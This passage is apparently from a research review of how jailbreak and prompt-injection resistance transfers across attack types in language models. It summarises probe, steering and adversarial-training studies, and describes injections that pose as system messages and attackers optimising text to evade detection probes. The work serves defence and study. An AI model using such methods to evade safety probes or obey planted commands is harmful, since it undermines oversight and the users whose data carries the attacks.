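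Cost is informative only at a fixed level of success. Researchers could count the queries an attacker needs to reach, say, 50% success, before and after training. An adapted transfer ratio would then be

ln(new method: queries after / before) / ln(trained method: queries after / before)

Suppose two attack methods each need 100 queries to succeed before training, and the one the model is trained against needs 10,000 afterwards. Transfer can be measured as the logarithmic increase in queries for the other method, divided by the same increase for the trained one. If the other method now needs 200 queries, the ratio is 0.15 and little resistance has transferred. If it needs 5,000, the ratio is 0.85. The attacker still succeeds in both cases, so the final success rate alone would not show the difference. Researchers would also have to hold the false alarm rate steady, since a model that rejects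 everything is very hard to attack.

The Gemini figures are not enough for this calculation. They give the number of queries used to produce each method's best text, but the best texts for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 had different success rates. TAP's lower query counts on Gemini 2.5 therefore don't mean that the newer model was easier to attack.

Success rates over repeated attempts are hard to interpret when scenarios differ in difficulty. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts instead of 200. Some scenarios were probably easy to attack and others very hard. The quick successes that AI4I found may have a similar explanation, with some harmful requests succeeding almost at once and others still failing after further rewriting. A single curve averaged over all scenarios can hide whether a model fails every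 time in a few situations or occasionally in all of them.

The types of successful attack give stronger hints. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the attacks that worked with and without defences that only add instructions to the prompt. Those instructions apparently did not help the model understand manipulation better. Against defences that trained the model, the attacks mostly worked by posing as messages from the system itself, which a model is supposed to obey.

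That resembles a fraudster who poses as the clerk's bank, which might fool even a person with a sound concept of fraud. But a planted command arrives in an email or web page, where only the user's correspondents and strangers can write. A model that reliably tracked where text came from could ignore the command however official it sounded. Shi and colleagues observe that current models do not perfectly separate instructions from data. The attacks may therefore succeed because the model mistakes the source, even if it has learned that only certain sources may give orders. Researchers could check this by asking the model, during an attack, who wrote the planted text. A wrong answer would suggest that it had confused the source. If it answered correctly but still obeyed the command, that would suggest it had not learned, or not applied, the rule about who may give orders.

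According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the most effective injections increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people through pretexts and false trust, rather than crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. Attackers would shift towards these subtler methods if models had learned a general concept of manipulation, but also if models had learned a long list of patterns that happened to include all the crude commands. To find out which the models had learned, researchers would need to let attackers search among crude methods that no developer had trained against.

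## What models represent internally when they are attacked

A language model that obeys a planted command may have failed to recognise the attack, or it may have recognised it and obeyed anyway. To investigate which happened, researchers can ask the model who wrote the command, and they can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text.

### How a probe works

Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers, and each layer produces 4,096 numbers for every token. To train a probe, researchers run a model on labelled prompts, such as attacks and harmless messages, and record the activations at a chosen point. They often choose the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed everything before it. They leave the model unchanged and train a small classifier to predict the label from the recorded numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe,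 gives each number a weight:

probability = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The label becomes more probable the further a prompt's activations lie along that direction.

If a probe trained to distinguish role-play jailbreaks from harmless prompts also detects optimised strings, the model probably represents the two attacks in a partly similar way, because the strings look like gibberish and share almost no wording with the role-play. The shared feature may not be manipulation, however. If both attacks ask for a poison recipe, the probe may only be detecting that the prompt is about poison.

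What a probe detects depends on the labels it was trained on. Researchers can label a prompt by whether it contains an attack, whether it asks for something harmful, or whether the model complied. A model with a general concept of manipulation should represent the presence of an attack similarly across attack families, and it could do so even if each family succeeded for a different reason.

### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

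In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tried the resulting prompts on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Half of the attempts in the probes' data had succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

When the training and test prompts used the same methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for two Llama models and a Mistral model, and at least 70% of the time for Qwen and Gemma. Before a model had written anything, then, its activations contained signs of whether an attack would work.

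The researchers then took the ten most successful methods, trained probes on nine of them, and tested the probes on the tenth, repeating this for each method. Average accuracy on the left-out method was typically under 70%, and individual probes often did worse than chance. A probe can do worse than chance when a feature that accompanies success in the methods it was trained on accompanies failure in the new one.

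Some of the probes' accuracy on known methods may have come from recognising the method. On Qwen, the median method succeeded 10% of the time and the best one more than 60%, so a probe that identified the method could often predict the outcome. This shortcut would not help with a method absent from its training data. Fomin's classifiers had a similar shortcut.

Mistral, the only one of the five models without explicit safety training, was the exception, since every type of probe did consistently better on held-out methods for it. Perhaps jailbreaks differ mainly in how they get around safety training. If so, success on a model with little such training may depend more on features that all methods share, such as how clearly the prompt states the request.

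To test whether the features affect behaviour, Kirch and colleagues used a small neural network as a non-linear probe and shifted the models' activations towards what it associated with success or failure while the models responded to 100 plain harmful requests. Shifts towards success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and shifts towards failure reduced it about as much as safety training on the same data. The features found with the probe therefore influence compliance. But the requests contained no jailbreaks, so the experiment does not show that any particular jailbreak works by changing those features.

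Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attack methods exploit different features of the prompt. They acknowledge that a universal feature may exist in a form their probes cannot detect.

### A change that many jailbreaks share

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this. For each type of jailbreak, they compared a model's activations on the same requests with and without the jailbreak. The average difference, called a jailbreak vector, describes how that type changes the model's internal state. They then subtracted each vector from the activations while the model processed successful jailbreaks of the same type and of other types.

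Almost all the jailbreaks stopped working. Even a vector built from GCG's gibberish prevented jailbreaks written in ordinary prose. The researchers suspected that the vectors all captured a drop in how harmful the request appeared to the model. To test this, they built a harmfulness vector from harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them, removed its component from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the experiment. The table shows the share of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked.

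| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Same vector without its harmfulness component | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

With the random vector as the baseline, removing the harmfulness component eliminated about 70% of the effect in the two Vicuna models, 48% in Qwen and 3% in MPT. Reduced harmfulness therefore explains much of what the jailbreaks had in common in the Vicuna models and Qwen, but almost none of it in MPT.

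The size of the drop in the harmfulness signal doesn't predict which jailbreaks work best. Asking for the answer as a poem reduced the signal more than most other jailbreak types did, but it succeeded on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B, compared with 97% for AIM, a role-play prompt.

Subtracting a vector is a blunt intervention that lowered Qwen's accuracy on a general knowledge test by as much as 16 percentage points. A vector that pushes a model towards refusal could stop every kind of jailbreak, regardless of how each one works. Successful jailbreaks all result in a model that does not refuse, so their vectors should have something in common even if the jailbreaks work in different ways. The finding is therefore compatible with Kirch and colleagues' results.

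### Training against the loss of the refusal feature

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, found a similar shared change and used it for training. They calculated a "refusal feature" as

r = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests

The refusal feature, despite its name, is almost the same contrast that Ball and colleagues call harmfulness. In three models, successful attacks of four kinds (GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-crafted jailbreaks) shifted the activations away from this feature. Resetting the feature to its value without the attack sharply reduced the attacks' success rates.

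The ReFAT method trains a model to refuse harmful requests while the feature is missing from its activations, so the model has to rely on other signs of harm. The training doesn't use any of the four attack methods, so all of them are new to the model. The table gives attack success rates for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. Ordinary refusal training used the same data but left the feature in place.

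| Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-crafted | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 92.4% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 88.4% |
| ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 88.4% |

General suspicion cannot easily explain why ReFAT worked better than ordinary refusal training, because both models answered the same share of harmless prompts from XSTest. However, the training data included other XSTest prompts, so this is a fairly easy test of whether the models had become too cautious.

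The result shows that training can produce resistance to several unfamiliar attack families by targeting an internal change they share. Harm recognition could also explain the resistance, since all the attacks were requests for something harmful. However, some GCG strings still worked on the trained Llama model when they led it to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues had computed the feature from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using more varied language.

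### Registering harm and complying anyway

Models usually refuse harmful requests, so a contrast between harmful and harmless requests can mix the signals for harmfulness and refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated them. According to a post with the same title, harmfulness was easiest to read at the last token of the user's instruction, and refusal slightly later, at the end of the formatting that follows the instruction.

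The researchers tested the distinction by adding a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The first result is the stronger evidence, because pushing a model towards refusal should not by itself make it say "Certainly". The second is ambiguous, since "No" is both the correct answer and a typical word of refusal. A commenter on the post objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that their refusal direction may produce words of refusal more than a decision to decline.

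Jailbreaks generally weakened the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some of them. Training models to accept harmful requests also barely changed the harmfulness signal. A detector based on this signal in a Qwen2 model correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion techniques, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety model. This is evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful despite its manipulative framing. It doesn't show whether the model also represents the manipulation, because the detector measures only the harmfulness of the request.

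Two later studies found a similar separation. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge in certain layers across five model families. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found that a probe still clearly detected harm in requests that four models had been led to answer.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ball and colleagues, who found that jailbreaks reduce the harmfulness signal. Part of the explanation may be that their measure also picked up some refusal. When they averaged over all the tokens of a prompt instead of using only the last one, the reductions were smaller in every model except MPT. The type of jailbreak also matters, because Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal stayed strong for only some types.

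### Presence and success in prompt injection

All of this research concerns harmful requests. A study of prompt injection can separate the presence of an attack from the harmfulness of the request. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with six models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to classify, translate or summarise a text, or answer questions about it, while a planted command told them to output a particular phrase. Some of the phrases were boasts about hacking, but many were harmless, such as "green tea and honey", so recognising harm would not help a model resist those commands.

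The researchers did not train their probes on ordinary activations. For each attention head, they measured how the last token divided its attention between the developer's instructions and the text:

ρ = attention to instructions / (attention to instructions + attention to text)

The ratio is near 1 when an attention head attends mostly to the instructions and near 0 when it attends mostly to the text. One probe used these ratios to predict whether a text contained an injection. A second probe, trained only on attacks, predicted whether the model would obey it.

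To test transfer, Qin and colleagues trained a separate presence probe on each of six attack types and tested it on all six. Some attacks only added a new command, while others included a statement that the original task was complete or a claim to an administrator's authority. On Qwen3-8B, all 36 pairings of training and test attacks had an AUROC of 1.000, so each probe ranked every attack above every clean text. The researchers repeated the test with four combinations of task and instructions and got the same result.

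The attack types were more alike than their names suggest, so the test measured nearer transfer than it appears to. Almost every attack included an instruction that the response must be exactly the target phrase, and all of them ended with the same order to output nothing else. Texts given for translation or summarising also seldom contain commands to the reader. The probes may therefore have detected any command in the text, whether legitimate or not. Running them on harmless texts that contain similar commands would test this.

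Presence and success need separate measurements. On attacks, the presence score predicted whether the model would obey with an AUROC of only 0.707, while the success probe reached 0.953. If the scores followed bell curves, these values would correspond to a d' of about 0.8 and 2.4. On Qwen3-8B, the presence probe relied on about 10 attention heads per task, while the success probe typically used 100 to 300, and the two sets barely overlapped.

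In one test on Qwen3-8B with a plain description of the task, the presence probe flagged all 500 attacks, but the model still followed the injected instructions in 178 of them. The model's internal activations therefore contained information about the injection even when the attack worked.

The same was true at every model size. The table below shows results for the three Qwen3 models. Its last two columns give the average share of attacks that the success probe predicted each model would resist. These predictions closely tracked the actual results. The fuller instructions marked where the text began and ended, repeated the task and told the model to ignore any commands in the text.

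| Parameters | AUROC for presence | Expected resistance, plain instructions | Expected resistance, fuller instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.000 | 42% | 52% |
| 8 billion | 1.000 | 36% | 81% |
| 32 billion | 1.000 | 21% | 84% |

The largest model was the most likely to obey the attacker when given plain instructions, but the most resistant when given fuller ones. Qin and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at following both kinds of instructions. The warning given to Gemini had a similar effect.

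The presence signal was also hard for attackers to hide. In a small test, attackers who could see the probes' scores optimised their text to evade the presence probe. Of the 100 attacks they produced, 99 succeeded on the undefended model, but the combined detector caught all 99. When attackers instead used GCG to evade the success probe, the detector missed 12 of the 45 successful attacks.

### Does presence generalise where success does not?

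These findings would be consistent if models represent the presence of an attack in a way that is general across methods, while the attack's success depends on the method. The studies measured different things, as the table shows.

| Study | What it measured | Transfer across attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Kirch and colleagues | Success | Poor for most models |
| Ball and colleagues | Changes caused by jailbreaks, and harmfulness | Jailbreak vectors worked across types, but reduced harmfulness did not predict success rates |
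| Yu and colleagues | A mixture of harmfulness and refusal | Four kinds of successful attack caused a similar change |
| Zhao and colleagues | Harmfulness and refusal separately | Refusal weakened generally, harmfulness only for some jailbreaks |
| Qin and colleagues | Presence, and success separately | Perfect for presence across six similar types; the matrix did not cover success |

The pattern fits the account, but no study tested both parts of it. Kirch and colleagues used only harmful requests, so they could not measure whether the presence of a jailbreak transfers separately from harm. Qin and colleagues could have tested their success probe on an injection type left out of its training, but did not. A failure where the presence probe succeeded would have made the case much stronger. The studies also used different attacks, models and internal measurements, any of which could explain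 the contrast.

It is also unclear how general the representation of presence is. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious requests from harmless ones, with more than 98% accuracy on familiar datasets. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests, the same probes detected at most 43.4%, and some detected none. These requests contained no jailbreaks, so the probes failed to recognise even plainly stated harm.

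Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful parts of requests with harmless ones, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled most of these requests malicious. For the Llama model, a probe classified only 20.6% of the altered AdvBench requests correctly. This rose to 96.0% when the researchers also rephrased the requests. The probe had evidently learned the style of the requests more than their content.

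The model may still have had a better representation of harm. The probes could separate their training data by style, so training did not require them to use such a representation. A failed probe is weak evidence that a representation is absent, just as a failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, because a different one might have succeeded. The same caution applies to the failures of Kirch and colleagues' probes on held-out attack methods.

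More varied training data seems to help. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) used 13 datasets of jailbreaks, injections and ordinary chat. It tested whether the differences between malicious and ordinary prompts in all but one source could be used to recognise malicious prompts in the remaining one. The AUROC was 0.93 for a Llama model and 0.96 for a Qwen model. For a Gemma model it was 0.74, but rose to 0.93 when the researchers added a sentence asking the model to classify the prompt.

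In the main tests on Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels A and B improved the overall ranking of prompts about as much as "malicious" and "benign". A model may therefore represent attacks more uniformly when it is prompted to classify them, and a probe may underestimate what the model can represent in other circumstances. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect true harmfulness. Their tests held out datasets rather than whole attack families, so similar attacks may have remained in the training data.

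### What probes leave open about training and size

A probe can detect information in a model that may not influence what the model does. Qin and colleagues' presence probe detected attacks that the model obeyed, and Zhao and colleagues' models internally represented harm in requests that they answered. In both cases, the weakness may lie in how the model uses this information. If so, training the model to act on what it already represents might help more than training it on more examples of attacks.

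Interventions can show that a feature affects behaviour, but to show that training created it, researchers need to compare the same model with and without adversarial training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. One had ordinary safety training. The other two had also learned to withstand disturbances, one in the numbers that represent the input tokens and the other in the activations of the fourth layer.

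The researchers measured how the activations differed between harmful and harmless requests. In the ordinary model, two directions accounted for 54% of the variation in these differences. The share was almost the same, 49%, in the model trained on disturbed inputs, but rose to 74% in the model trained on disturbed activations. When they removed each model's own refusal direction, the ordinary model still refused 20% of harmful requests, the model trained on disturbed inputs refused 38%, and the model trained on disturbed activations refused 17%.

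The version trained on disturbed activations came to depend heavily on a few directions. ReFAT, another form of adversarial training, had the opposite effect. When Yu and colleagues removed the refusal feature from a Llama 3 model, attacks succeeded 53.3% of the time before ReFAT training and 10.4% afterwards. However, both comparisons concern how models represent harmful requests and refusal, so they don't show whether training gave the models a more general representation of attacks.

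Comparisons across model sizes give no consistent answer either. Ball and colleagues found that vectors for different jailbreak types were more alike in their two larger models (13 and 14 billion parameters), which could mean that larger models represent jailbreaks more uniformly, but only the two Vicuna models came from the same family. Wang and colleagues' probes failed on new datasets at every model size from 4 to 72 billion parameters. Probes trained on one dataset caught 29.0% of HarmBench requests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 13.0% with the 70-billion-parameter version, but they did better with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model than with a 7-billion-parameter one.

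Qin and colleagues' presence probes scored perfectly at every model size, so they could not show any improvement in larger models. Their results do show that size can change how a model responds to an attack without measurably changing whether probes can detect the attack inside it. None of these studies varied both size and adversarial training, so they cannot show whether the same training produces a more general representation in a larger model.
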